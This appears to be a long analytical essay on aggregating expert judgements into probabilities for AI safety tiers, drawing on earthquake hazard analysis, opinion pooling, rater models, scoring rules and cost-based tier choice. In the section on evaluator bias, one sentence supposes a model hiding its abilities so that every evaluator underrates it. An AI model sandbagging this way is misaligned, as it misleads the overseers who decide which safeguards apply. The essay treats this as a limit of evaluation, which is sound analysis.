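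A site at 0.49 g is in category C and one at 0.51 g is in category D, even though the uncertainty in either figure is likely to be much larger than the gap between them. The category can make a real difference to the cost of a building, because a building that relies on a concrete frame may use intermediate reinforcement detailing in category C but needs the most demanding detailing in category D. A revision of the national hazard model, which comes about every six years, could move a site across the threshold even if the ground has not changed.

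Under the standard, the force that a given type of structure must withstand rises smoothly with the design shaking, so it hardly changes between 0.49 g and 0.51 g. Only some requirements, such as which types of frame are allowed, change suddenly at the threshold. But the category, like a Red List listing, does not show how close a case was to the threshold.

### Are branch weights probabilities?

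The hazard calculation treats weights as probabilities, but experts do not always choose them as probabilities. At Yucca Mountain, experts estimated quantities such as the typical peak shaking four kilometres from a magnitude 6.5 earthquake on a certain type of fault. Hanks and colleagues think the weights in that study can count as probabilities, because they describe uncertainty about a number that has a true value. In PEGASOS, by contrast, experts weighted whole models by their relative scientific merit.

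A model's merit can differ from its probability of being true. Every model is a simplification, so it is hard to say what a 30% chance that one of them is "true" would mean. Rival models may also share data and assumptions. If three models have equal weights and someone publishes a close copy of one, weighting all four equally raises the copied view's share from a third to a half, though nobody has learned anything new about earthquakes.

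If the weights only express merit, the mean is not really a probability, and the 84th percentile means only that 84% of the weight is on estimates at or below it. These figures are still useful for showing how much experts disagree, but they are a weaker basis for a rule such as "design for a 5% chance in 50 years".

The Yucca Mountain method avoids much of this problem, but experts must answer an enormous number of narrow questions. The person who led the ground-shaking part of PEGASOS thought it more important that outsiders could follow the reasoning. A reasonable compromise is for the experts to weight whole models and then check whether the resulting range of shaking reflects their own beliefs. If it doesn't, they should change the weights.

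Precise-looking weights can also hide how little evidence there is. The National Academies panel thought the statistical methods SSHAC recommended were sometimes more sophisticated than the data warranted. Some past logic trees had around 10<sup>20</sup> combinations of branches, but many of the branches turn out not to matter. Simplified versions of the Yucca Mountain and PEGASOS models kept the main features of the uncertainty and ran about 100 times faster. However, analysts made these versions years later, and the original evaluators did not check them.

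### Are the experts' ranges too narrow?

The NRC accepts that expert judgments are often biased. People tend to overestimate what they know and to stay close to the first number they hear. Experts may also consider only published models, which might all miss the same possibility.

As a precaution, evaluators have to defend their ranges against proponents and reviewers. In some studies, analysts rescaled early results to show evaluators which questions mattered without revealing the actual strength of shaking, which might have stuck in their minds. The NRC also advises against writing up preliminary models in detail, since people who have put a lot of work into a first opinion may be reluctant to change it. But without those write-ups, outsiders can't see how much the discussion changed people's opinions or whether an expert gave in to pressure. In Clarke and colleagues' study of insect ratings,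 by contrast, readers can compare the assessors' answers before and after they saw each other's work.

The NRC is probably too optimistic when it says that the most effective way to counter experts' biases is to tell experts about them. An expert who knows that people are overconfident still doesn't know how much to widen a range. Earthquake experts rarely find out whether they were right, so they have few chances to learn.

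Agreement between studies is also weaker evidence than it looks. Hanks and colleagues observed that only five or six Americans were acknowledged leaders in estimating ground shaking, and that the same people had worked on one major study after another for 20 years. Nobody had repeated a full study with a different group to see whether it produced the same range. The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove a study has captured the right range, and relies on the quality of the process and the reviewers' approval.

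Estimates can be too high as well as too narrow. When analysts extended the Yucca Mountain results to shaking with a yearly chance of one in 100 million, they got extremely strong ground motions. PEGASOS responded by setting maximum values, and the Department of Energy funded research into the physical limits of shaking. Analysts found the problem by calculating hazard for such rare shaking, and more discussion among the same experts might not have revealed it.

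### Can observed shaking test the estimates?

One site can't provide much of a test of a hazard map. If a map correctly gives a 10% chance that shaking will exceed a certain level within 50 years, there is a 90% chance that the site will see no such shaking in that time. If such shaking does occur, it may just be bad luck.

A model can still fail clearly if it leaves out something that then happens. Before 2011, Japan's official hazard model did not include a magnitude 9 earthquake off the Tohoku coast. When one struck that year, bad luck could not explain the model's failure, as it could have if the model had given the earthquake a low probability. A logic tree would have helped only if someone had proposed a branch for such an earthquake and the evaluators had kept it.

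Combining many sites makes a better test. Suppose all 69 sites in the Livermore study had the same hazard as the four-branch example, and people recorded the shaking at each for 50 years, giving 3,450 site-years of evidence. The expected number of exceedances would be about 0.7 under branch 1 and about 10 under branch 4, so a record with none would be strong evidence against branch 4. In reality the evidence would be weaker, because one earthquake can shake several sites at once, so their records are not independent.

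Nuclear regulators also care about much rarer shaking, with a yearly chance of around one in 10,000. At that rate, we would expect only about 0.3 exceedances in the same 3,450 site-years. A record with no exceedances would be consistent with that rate, but also with a rate three times higher or lower.

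## How can several judgements be turned into probabilities over tiers?

Earthquake analysts give rival models weights and average the results. AI evaluators could do the same if each of them stated a probability for every tier. Suppose five evaluators have tested an AI model under a scheme with four tiers, in which strict safeguards begin at tier 3:

| Evaluator | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 3 or above |
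|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| E | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Plain average | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

If the evaluators each vote for the tier they think most likely, tier 2 wins by three votes to two. But on average they see a 40% chance that the model belongs in tier 3 or above. The result doesn't reflect this because A's 60% for tier 2 counts as a full vote, while the 30% that A put on the higher tiers isn't counted. Evaluators can vote unanimously and still have a lot of doubt. If all five had put tier 2 at 55% and tier 3 at 45%, tier 2 would have won by five votes to none, even though the chance of tier 3 would have been higher than in the table.

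### Averaging or multiplying

Statisticians call a weighted average of probabilities a linear pool. For each tier k, it is the sum of the evaluators' probabilities p, each multiplied by that evaluator's weight w:

linear pool = w<sub>A</sub> p<sub>A</sub>(k) + w<sub>B</sub> p<sub>B</sub>(k) + … + w<sub>E</sub> p<sub>E</sub>(k)

The weights add up to one, so in a plain average of five evaluators each weight is 0.2. The main alternative is the logarithmic pool, which multiplies the probabilities after raising each to the power of its weight. A constant, c, then rescales the results so that the tiers add up to one:

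logarithmic pool = c × p<sub>A</sub>(k)<sup>w<sub>A</sub></sup> × p<sub>B</sub>(k)<sup>w<sub>B</sub></sup> × … × p<sub>E</sub>(k)<sup>w<sub>E</sub></sup>

With equal weights, the two methods give these results:

| Method | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 15% | 45% | 32% | 8% |
| Logarithmic | 13% | 53% | 34% | 0% |
| Logarithmic, if C moves 1% from tier 2 to tier 4 | 13% | 49% | 32% | 6% |

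C's zero removes tier 4 from the logarithmic pool, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect. The other four evaluators thought tier 4 possible, and D gave it 20%. The pooled probability would have been 6% if C had written 1%, and 4% if C had written 0.1%. C may never have thought hard about the difference between 0.1% and zero. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014), Dietrich and List avoid the problem by allowing only non-zero probabilities, but then someone has to choose the smallest probability an evaluator may write.

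There are still good reasons to take low probabilities seriously. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on forming beliefs with limited information, gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert checks under the first bed, another checks under the second, and neither sees a monster. Each gives almost no probability to the bed they checked and splits the rest evenly between the other two. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed, but the linear pool gives that only 50%, while the logarithmic pool gives it 95%. If C had run a test that really excluded tier 4, the other evaluators' guesses should not have kept that tier in consideration.

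The logarithmic pool's result also changes when someone merges or splits categories. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) shows this with forecasts of heavy rain, light rain and no rain. In the five-evaluator example, pooling all four tiers gives a 34% chance of tier 3 or above, while pooling the answers to the question "is it tier 3 or above?" gives 37%. Most of that gap comes from C's zero, but a gap can remain without any zeros. The linear pool gives 40% either way, which helps when developers redraw their tiers, as OpenAI did when it dropped "low" and "medium".

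The linear pool is inconsistent in a different way when new evidence arrives. Suppose a further test gives a result that is four times as likely if the model is in tier 3 or above. If the evaluators pool first and then update the pooled figure, the chance of tier 3 or above rises from 40% to 73%. If they update individually and then pool, it rises to only 67%. The logarithmic pool of the yes-or-no answers gives 70% in either order. Dietrich and List worry that somebody could exploit such a difference by choosing when to disclose a result. Elkin and Pettigrew are less troubled, because they think evaluators who gave the new result a higher chance beforehand should gain weight once it arrives. If the weights change in that way, both orders give the same figure.

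For safety tiers, the linear pool is probably the better default, because no single evaluator can rule out the top tier by giving it zero probability. The thesis reports that logarithmic pooling typically does better on real forecasts, and Dietrich and List argue that linear pooling is a fair compromise between opinions rather than the best use of evidence. An organisation that prefers the logarithmic pool for these reasons should at least ask any evaluator who gives a tier zero probability to explain why.

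### Weighting evaluators by their record

Equal weights are hard to justify if some evaluators have been right much more often than others. The best-known way to set unequal weights is Cooke's classical model, which *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes. Experts give a range for each of a set of "seed" questions whose answers the organiser knows. They score well on calibration if the truth falls inside their ranges about as often as they said it would, and well on informativeness if their ranges are narrow. Their weights depend on both scores, so an expert cannot get a high weight just by giving very wide ranges.

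The weights strongly affect the result in the example. If D gets 60% of the weight and the others 10% each, the chance of tier 3 or above rises from 40% to 55%. If C gets the 60% instead, the chance falls to 25%. A developer that chose the weights after seeing the judgements could therefore largely determine the result, so it should fix them beforehand.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) tests the method on eight simulated experts, with 20 seed questions to set the weights and 40 new questions to check them. Weights that kept every expert in the pool reduced the error score by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. A common refinement excludes experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off, which is chosen to give the best combined result on the seed questions. This put almost all the weight on one or two experts and gained little or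 nothing on new questions, presumably because it favoured experts who had been lucky on the seed questions.

The method also needs more questions than organisers usually have. The 2020 comparison cites Bolger and Rowe's estimate that ten seed questions are too few to show whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Nobody knows the true tier of anywhere near that many AI models. Evaluators could instead forecast results that will soon be known, such as a model's score on a new test, but someone who predicts scores well may be poor at judging whether a model could help build a weapon.

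A short track record may still be enough to spot very poor evaluators. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) uses weights like Cooke's to combine answers from several language models. Simple averages and majority votes were competitive when all the models were strong, but weighting had a clearer advantage when some were unreliable.

### When evaluators share the same evidence

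Five evaluators who have read the same test report know much less between them than five who ran separate tests. The thesis illustrates this with a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely at the start. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and each puts the chance of heads next time at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the right combined answer is also 2/3. If they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice, and the right answer is 3/4. Averaging gives 2/3 in both cases, so when the evidence is separate, the average stays too close to the starting probability of 1/2. Forecasters correct for this by extremising, which means moving the pooled probability further from the starting one.

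This correction can be very large. Suppose all five evaluators started with a 20% chance of tier 3 or above, then ran independent tests, and four of them raised their estimates. Multiplying the starting odds by all five changes in the odds gives a 95% chance of tier 3 or above, though no single evaluator went higher than 70%. If they had all started at 50%, the same final estimates would mean that three of the five had lowered their estimates, and the combined chance would be only 7%. Extremising sensibly therefore requires knowing the starting point, which evaluators of AI models rarely state.

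*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that forecasts from people who work closely together need little extremising, while forecasts from very different sources need a lot. Evaluators of a frontier model often rely on the same benchmarks, the same developer's report and the same early version of the model, so a plain average of their judgements is usually safer than an extremised one.

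Shared evidence also makes a large panel look more reliable than it is. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) shows that any number of perfectly correlated experts are no more accurate than one. When the correlation is partial, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent evaluators as n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of evaluators and r is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, five evaluators are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just under two.

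If some evaluators share much more evidence than others, the organiser can group them. For example, A and E gave almost the same probabilities. If both had relied only on the developer's report, it would be fairer to count them as one evaluator. The pooled chance of tier 3 or above would then rise only slightly, from 40% to 42.5%, but the vote for tier 2 would become a tie.

### Is the evaluator strict or the model dangerous?

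When D puts a model in tier 3, the model may be dangerous, or D may give everything a high tier. An average cannot separate the two explanations, but earlier ratings can. Suppose the five evaluators also rated three older models:

| Evaluator | Older model 1 | Older model 2 | Older model 3 | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
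| E | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

D has always given ratings at least one tier higher than everyone else's, so D's rating of 3 for the new model is not surprising. B's rating of 3 is more worrying because B had always agreed with A and E until now.

An ordinal model turns this reasoning into a calculation. It assumes that each AI model has a hidden severity, θ, on a continuous scale, and that cut points, τ, divide the scale into tiers. Each evaluator perceives the severity with a personal bias, b, and some random noise of size s. In one common version, the chance that an evaluator puts an AI model above a given cut point is:

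1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ + b − τ)/s</sup>)

Suppose tiers 2, 3 and 4 begin at severities of 1, 2 and 3, and an AI model has a severity of 1.5, in the middle of tier 2. An unbiased evaluator with noise of 0.5 has a 27% chance of placing it in tier 3 or above. An evaluator with the same noise and a bias of +1 has a 73% chance, the same as an unbiased evaluator rating a model with a severity of 2.5. It is impossible to distinguish these two cases from one rating, but a computer can do so by finding the severities, biases, noise levels and cut points that best fit a whole table of ratings.

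The result is an estimate of each AI model's severity with a margin of error, which together give a probability for each tier. If the estimate is 1.8 with a standard error of 0.4, and the errors follow a normal curve, the probabilities of the four tiers are about 2%, 67%, 31% and 0.1%.

The evaluators must rate overlapping sets of AI models. If D rated only new models and A only old ones, we could not tell from the ratings whether D was strict or the new models were worse. The calculation also requires many ratings. The table above has only 20, and fitting an ordinal model with a separate bias and noise level for each evaluator would mean estimating 14 independent quantities from them. Evaluators could get more data by rating hundreds of individual test results instead of a handful of whole AI models.

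Two errors would stay hidden however much such data there was, because the calculation measures bias relative to the group. If a model hides its abilities and all five evaluators underrate it, the ratings will not show the mistake. An evaluator who reads a vague threshold more broadly than the others will look biased, even if that reading is the better one.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental-health AI, found that one expert consistently gave AI responses lower marks for quality and higher marks for potential harm than the other experts did. It attributed this to a coherent clinical view that put more weight on cultural context and therapeutic engagement. Subtracting that expert's "bias" would remove that view from the results without anyone having shown that it was wrong. The experts' scores for the likelihood and severity of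 harm were correlated at 0.91, which suggests that they hardly distinguished the two.

### Rater models in AI evaluation

Researchers now use ordinal models to study AI systems that act as raters. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments by answering ten questions about hatefulness that people had already answered. They used the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. In this model, the odds of a rater choosing one answer over the one just below it depend on the comment's hatefulness, the question's difficulty, the rater's reluctance to give high ratings and the cut point between the two answers.

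All nine models gave high ratings more readily than the median human did. Reversing the order of the questions made most of them more reluctant to do so, and the effect was statistically significant for the four least capable. The largest shift nearly halved one model's odds of moving up a category. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) found even greater sensitivity to procedure. Changing the scoring protocol moved four AI raters' average scores by 22 to 46 points out of 100. A correction for strictness estimated from one questionnaire may therefore be badly wrong for another.

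More elaborate versions relax the assumption that everyone uses the same cut points. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a test of creativity, gives each AI judge its own cut points and sensitivity to real differences in quality. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) also accounts for the effect of practice on raters. Strictness can drift over time, according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), so an evaluator's record from two years ago may not describe how they judge today. But each added feature requires more ratings to estimate, and tier decisions produce few ratings.

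### How much do the evaluators agree?

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two evaluators choose the same tier. It ignores how far apart they are when they differ, and how often they would agree by luck. Weighted kappa corrects for both:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Weighted kappa usually measures disagreement as the square of the number of tiers between two ratings, so a gap of three tiers counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Suppose two evaluators rate 20 models, agree on 14 and differ by one tier on the other six. The average squared gap is 6/20, or 0.3. One evaluator put 5, 8, 5 and 2 models in the four tiers, and the other put 5, 7, 5 and 3. If they had assigned models to tiers at random, keeping these totals, the expected average squared gap would have been 1.88. Weighted kappa is 1 − 0.3/1.88, or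 0.84. Without the weighting, kappa would be 0.58, because all disagreements would count equally, whatever their size.

Krippendorff's alpha, which Turbé and colleagues used for their parakeet experts, also compares observed with expected disagreement. It works for any number of evaluators, even if some of them didn't rate every model. Its ordinal version measures the distance between two tiers by how many ratings lie between them, so it doesn't require equal steps between tiers, as squared gaps do.

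Alpha can be low because some evaluators are stricter than others, even when they rank the models similarly. If one evaluator rates six models 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 3, and another rates every model one tier higher, their rankings are identical but alpha with squared gaps is only 0.5. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative teams, alpha among the four raters was close to zero, mainly because their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Yet the correlations between their scores for the teams were between 0.35 and 0.55, so they partly agreed about which teams were better. The difference in strictness still matters for a tier decision because it affects which side of the threshold a model falls on. Evaluators can resolve it by agreeing on what the tiers mean, but more testing would not help.

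A high alpha can be misleading too. Sachdeva and Boudol found an alpha of 0.76 for a question about violence, though the cut points between its five answers were out of order. The AI raters agreed with one another but didn't use the scale sensibly. In *AGC-Bench*, AI judges agreed most on tasks with concrete scoring rules and least on short, subjective ones, which suggests clearer thresholds would help evaluators agree.

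### Scoring the probabilities later

If the true tier eventually becomes known, organisers can check whose probabilities were best. To reward honesty, they need a "proper" scoring rule, under which people do best by reporting what they really believe. The thesis shows that paying evaluators in proportion to the probability they gave the right answer encourages exaggeration. Someone who thinks a yes-or-no outcome is 60% likely earns most, on average, by reporting 100%.

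The ranked probability score is a proper rule designed for ordered categories. For each threshold, the organiser adds up the evaluator's probabilities for the tiers below it and subtracts 1 if the true tier is below the threshold, or 0 if it is not. The score is the sum of the squares of these differences, so lower is better. Suppose the model turns out to belong in tier 3. The linear pool put 0.15 below the first threshold, 0.60 below the second and 0.92 below the third, so its score is:

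(0.15 − 0)² + (0.60 − 0)² + (0.92 − 1)² = 0.39

| Forecast | Score if the truth is tier 2 | Score if the truth is tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| D | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| E | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Linear pool | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Certain of tier 2, as the vote implies | 0 | 1.00 |

The score gives a larger penalty to probability placed further from the true tier. If the true tier is 3, an evaluator who was certain of tier 1 gets 2.00, twice the penalty for being certain of tier 2. The linear pool's score is never worse than the average of the evaluators' scores, though it can be worse than the best evaluator's score.

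A single result is weak evidence of an evaluator's skill, since D would look brilliant if the true tier were 3 and poor if it were 2. Finding out the true tier at all is a harder problem. With Astra, OpenAI took less than a month to go from being unable to rule out Critical cyber capability to confirming it. If its staff had written down probabilities at the start, OpenAI could soon have scored them. But investigators can hardly ever prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability, while they can confirm that it has one by demonstrating it. Records will therefore contain too many models that turned out to be dangerous, which makes evaluators who always give high tiers look more accurate than they are.

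### Bayesian networks for cyber thresholds

Evaluators can also estimate the causes of a risk separately and calculate the tier probabilities from those estimates. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, after reviewing the cyber thresholds of leading AI companies. They found that companies generally treat thresholds as yes-or-no cut-offs and define them with words such as "meaningful" and "significant", though a few have used numbers. Magic, an AI developer, refers to a tenfold fall in the cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. In a 2023 draft, OpenAI proposed a doubling of productivity on key hacking tasks, but it later dropped the figure.

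Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks, the diagrams of linked probabilities that Newton proposed for the Red List. At the end of the network is a risk level, which could be Low, Medium, High or Intolerable. Take an invented network for phishing with only two causes. There is a 60% chance that a model can write expert-quality messages and a 70% chance that email filters are strong:

| Messages | Filters | Chance of this combination | Chance that risk is High or Intolerable |
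|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Weak | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Expert | Strong | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Not expert | Weak | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Not expert | Strong | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives a 32% chance that the risk is High or Intolerable. If a new test shows that the model writes expert-quality messages, only the first two rows remain possible and the chance rises to 45%. Anyone who disagrees with that figure can point to the number in the table they would change.

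Jackson and colleagues admit that there may not be enough data to fill in a large network, that industry reports may exaggerate threats to sell products, and that the network's structure will need regular review. They also accept that society should decide how much risk is intolerable. But they are too hopeful when they argue that a network turns vague terms into measurable quantities. Somebody still has to define "expert-quality", so much of the vagueness may just move from the threshold into the network.

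*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) fills in networks for nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimate yearly economic damage from the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the harm each successful attack does. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how these factors would change as AI models solved harder benchmark tasks. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again.

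To combine the estimates, a computer repeatedly picked one expert at random and drew every quantity from that expert's answers. This amounts to a linear pool with equal weights, and it keeps each expert's views together instead of mixing one person's pessimism about attackers with another's optimism about damage. The calculation produces a distribution of possible damage, not tiers, but if a regulator set tier thresholds in dollars, the probability of each tier would be the share of draws in which the damage fell within its thresholds.

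The experts varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average. The correlation ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the starting value for attackers without AI, apparently by overlooking that value.

Each expert had to make about 50 estimates per round for a single kind of attack, so the team used a language model to simulate experts for the other eight kinds. On the ransomware network, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and they predicted much less total risk. They also disagreed with one another less than the humans, so relying on them could make the result too low and too certain.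 Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

The benchmarks will also need replacing once models solve every task, as Claude Mythos Preview did on one of them.

### When a range is more honest

A tier distribution can make guesses look like measurements, so evaluators who cannot justify their numbers may do better to give a plausible range, much as Red List assessors do with fuzzy numbers. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a compromise in which the group reports the span of its members' probabilities. The five evaluators would then report a 10% to 70% chance of tier 3 or above. This span shows that they disagree, but not that only C was below 30%. Adding evaluators can widen the span but never narrow it, so a large panel may report a span close to 0% to 100%.

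A range of tiers can be just as uninformative. If the evaluators listed every tier with a pooled chance of at least 5%, they would report "tiers 1 to 4", which rules out none of them. With a cut-off of 10%, they would report "tiers 1 to 3" and omit the 8% chance of the most dangerous tier. When evaluators have reasons for their numbers, as they might after months of testing, the distribution is more useful than either.

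The case for reporting a range of tiers is strongest when the threshold is vague. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold requires a model to attack "many" well-protected systems. Suppose evaluators think there is a 90% chance that a model can attack at least two such systems and a 20% chance that it can attack at least twenty. The chance that it is Critical is then 90% if "many" means two and 20% if it means twenty. Reporting the average, 55%, would combine their knowledge of the model with an arbitrary choice to give both meanings equal weight, which no test could show to be wrong. They should report "High to Critical", with the probability under each reading. Whoever wrote the threshold could then see that replacing "many" with a number would reduce the uncertainty more than another month of testing.

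## When one tier must be chosen, which should it be?

Which safeguards to apply depends on the probability of each tier and on how bad it would be to choose a tier that is too low or too high. On average, the five evaluators gave tiers 1 to 4 probabilities of 15%, 45%, 32% and 8%. Tier 2, 3 or 4 could be the right choice, depending on how bad each error would be.

### A rule based on the cost of errors

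Suppose that classifying a model too low causes a loss of u for each tier of error, because a dangerous model gets weak safeguards. Classifying it too high causes a loss of o for each tier, through expense, delay and reduced usefulness.

A developer can start at tier 1 and ask whether to move up one tier at a time. Let F be the cumulative probability, meaning the chance that the model belongs in the current tier or a lower one. Moving up wastes o if it does, and saves u if the model belongs higher. The move is worthwhile when:

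u × (1 − F) > o × F, or equivalently F < u/(u + o)

The developer should therefore stop at the lowest tier whose cumulative probability reaches u/(u + o). In the example, the cumulative probabilities are 15%, 60%, 92% and 100%:

| Cost ratio, u to o | Cumulative probability needed | Chosen tier | Expected cost of tiers 1, 2, 3, 4 (if o = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 2 | 1.33, 0.63, 0.83, 1.67 |
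| 9 to 1 | 90% | 3 | 11.97, 4.47, 1.47, 1.67 |
| 19 to 1 | 95% | 4 | 25.27, 9.27, 2.27, 1.67 |

Nobody can measure these costs exactly. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical, highly uncertain decisions and to harms that are hard to quantify. But anyone who picks a tier is acting as if some ratio were right, even if they never state it. A rough ratio can be enough. In the example, tier 3 is the best choice for any ratio between 1.5 and 11.5, so people who disagree about whether the ratio is 3 or 10 can still agree on the tier.

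Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, set out an equivalent rule for weather warnings. The forecaster issues the highest warning for which the chance of conditions at least that bad exceeds o/(u + o). Errors at one threshold can matter more than errors at another without changing the choice, as long as the ratio of u to o stays the same. The rule therefore works on an ordinal scale.

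It can fail if the ratio changes from one threshold to the next. Suppose every error carries a penalty of 1, except that missing the threshold between tiers 3 and 4 carries a penalty of 19. Taken separately, the 40% chance of tier 3 or above is too low to justify moving into tier 3, yet the 8% chance of tier 4 is high enough to justify moving into tier 4. The developer then has to calculate the total expected penalty for each tier. The totals for tiers 1 to 4 are 2.77, 2.07, 2.27 and 1.67, so tier 4 has the lowest. Taggart and colleagues advise against mixing ratios in one public warning service, and suggest separate warnings if different ratios are necessary.

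### Agreeing about the model but not the tier

Three evaluators could all accept the pooled distribution and still name tiers 2, 3 and 4, because they have different cost ratios in mind.

Evaluators can also name the same tier even though they disagree about the model. Evaluator A saw a 30% chance of tier 3 or above, and D saw a 70% chance. If A thinks under-classification is nine times as bad as over-classification and D thinks the two are equally bad, both will name tier 3.

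Publishing the distribution and the cost ratio separately would let readers see which one they disagree with. It would also let different people supply each one. Evaluators know more than most people about what a model can do, but they have no special authority to decide how much inconvenience is worth accepting to avoid a catastrophe.

A stated ratio also makes it possible to check decisions later. Taggart and colleagues compared two sets of rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales over two years, one produced by an automated system and the other edited by meteorologists. They counted a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm. The overall scores were statistically indistinguishable, but the errors were very different. The automated system would have missed 37 of the 114 occasions of very heavy rain, and the meteorologists 13. The meteorologists would have given 80 false alarms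 for very heavy rain, and the automated system 6. The meteorologists' forecasts would have scored better with a less cautious cut-off, but without a stated ratio there would be no way to tell whether they had given too many false alarms.

### The rule-out standard needs a tolerance

Evidence almost never reduces a probability to zero, so a developer that applies the rule-out standard needs a tolerance, which is the largest chance a higher tier can have and still be ruled out. In the example, the chance of tier 4 is 8%, so a developer with a tolerance of 10% chooses tier 3, while one with a tolerance of 5% can't rule out tier 4 and has to choose it.

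The tolerance equals o/(u + o), so choosing it amounts to choosing how bad under-classification is relative to over-classification. A tolerance of 10% makes sense if under-classification is nine times as bad, and 5% if it is nineteen times as bad. The lowest answer in Anthropic's staff survey could support only a tolerance of 50%, which makes sense only if the two errors are equally bad. Anthropic's old requirement that a model be "sufficiently far" from a threshold included no such figure. IUCN suggests a number for the Red List, though its risk tolerance is a position within a range of estimates rather than a probability.

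The case for a low tolerance for risk is that some harm is catastrophic and irreversible. A developer that was too cautious can remove safeguards later, but nobody can undo an epidemic or reliably recover every copy of a stolen model. Excess caution may also bring some benefit. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL3 Protections*, its announcement about Claude Opus 4, that applying the stricter protections early let it develop and refine them before it needed them. However, the estimated harm from choosing too low a tier should include only harm that stricter safeguards would have prevented. If criminals could do the same damage with another company's model, the benefit of the higher tier may be much smaller than the damage.

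A low tolerance produces many false alarms. If 100 models each have an 11% chance of belonging in a higher tier, a developer with a 10% tolerance would put them all there, and about 89 wouldn't belong. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, reports that more than nine months after Anthropic applied the stricter protections to Opus 4, and despite a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls the situation where a developer can show neither that risk is low nor that it is high the "grey zone", and thinks a developer could stay there for a long time. He also worries that expensive safeguards with modest benefits will distract safety staff, encourage people to follow the letter of the rules rather than their purpose, and provoke a backlash against safety work.

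The best reply is that the rule already counts false alarms. If the nine-to-one ratio is right, preventing 11 misses is worth 89 false alarms. Long uncertainty doesn't show that the first decision was wrong, but it does increase o, because nine months of unnecessary safeguards are a greater burden than one month. Developers can reduce o by making safeguards narrower. Anthropic, for example, aimed its filters at extended help with weapons and expected them to add only moderate computing costs, although they sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Taggart and colleagues cite research by LeClerc and Joslyn which suggests that false alarms damage public trust in weather forecasts only moderately, and that well-explained probabilities have a stronger positive effect. People may react differently to warnings about AI.

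Another objection is that the standard has no natural stopping point. If doubt is enough to put a model in tier 3, it could also justify tier 4 or any tier above it, since some doubt about those tiers will usually remain. Fixing the tolerance in advance solves this in principle, but the choice of tier may then depend on small probabilities that nobody can estimate well. In the example, the 8% average for tier 4 depends heavily on D, who gave it 20%. Without D, the average falls to 5%, and a developer with a 5% tolerance would choose tier 3 instead of tier 4. When one person's estimate decides the tier, the developer should ask that person to explain specifically how the model could do what the higher tier describes, and have others try to refute the explanation.

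The standard also creates pressure to loosen thresholds or safeguards. Anthropic's old policy would have required protection against state-backed attackers once models crossed the next thresholds. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide this in time without pausing or drastically slowing development. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. GovAI notes that an incentive not to declare that thresholds have been crossed could give a misleading picture of the risk.

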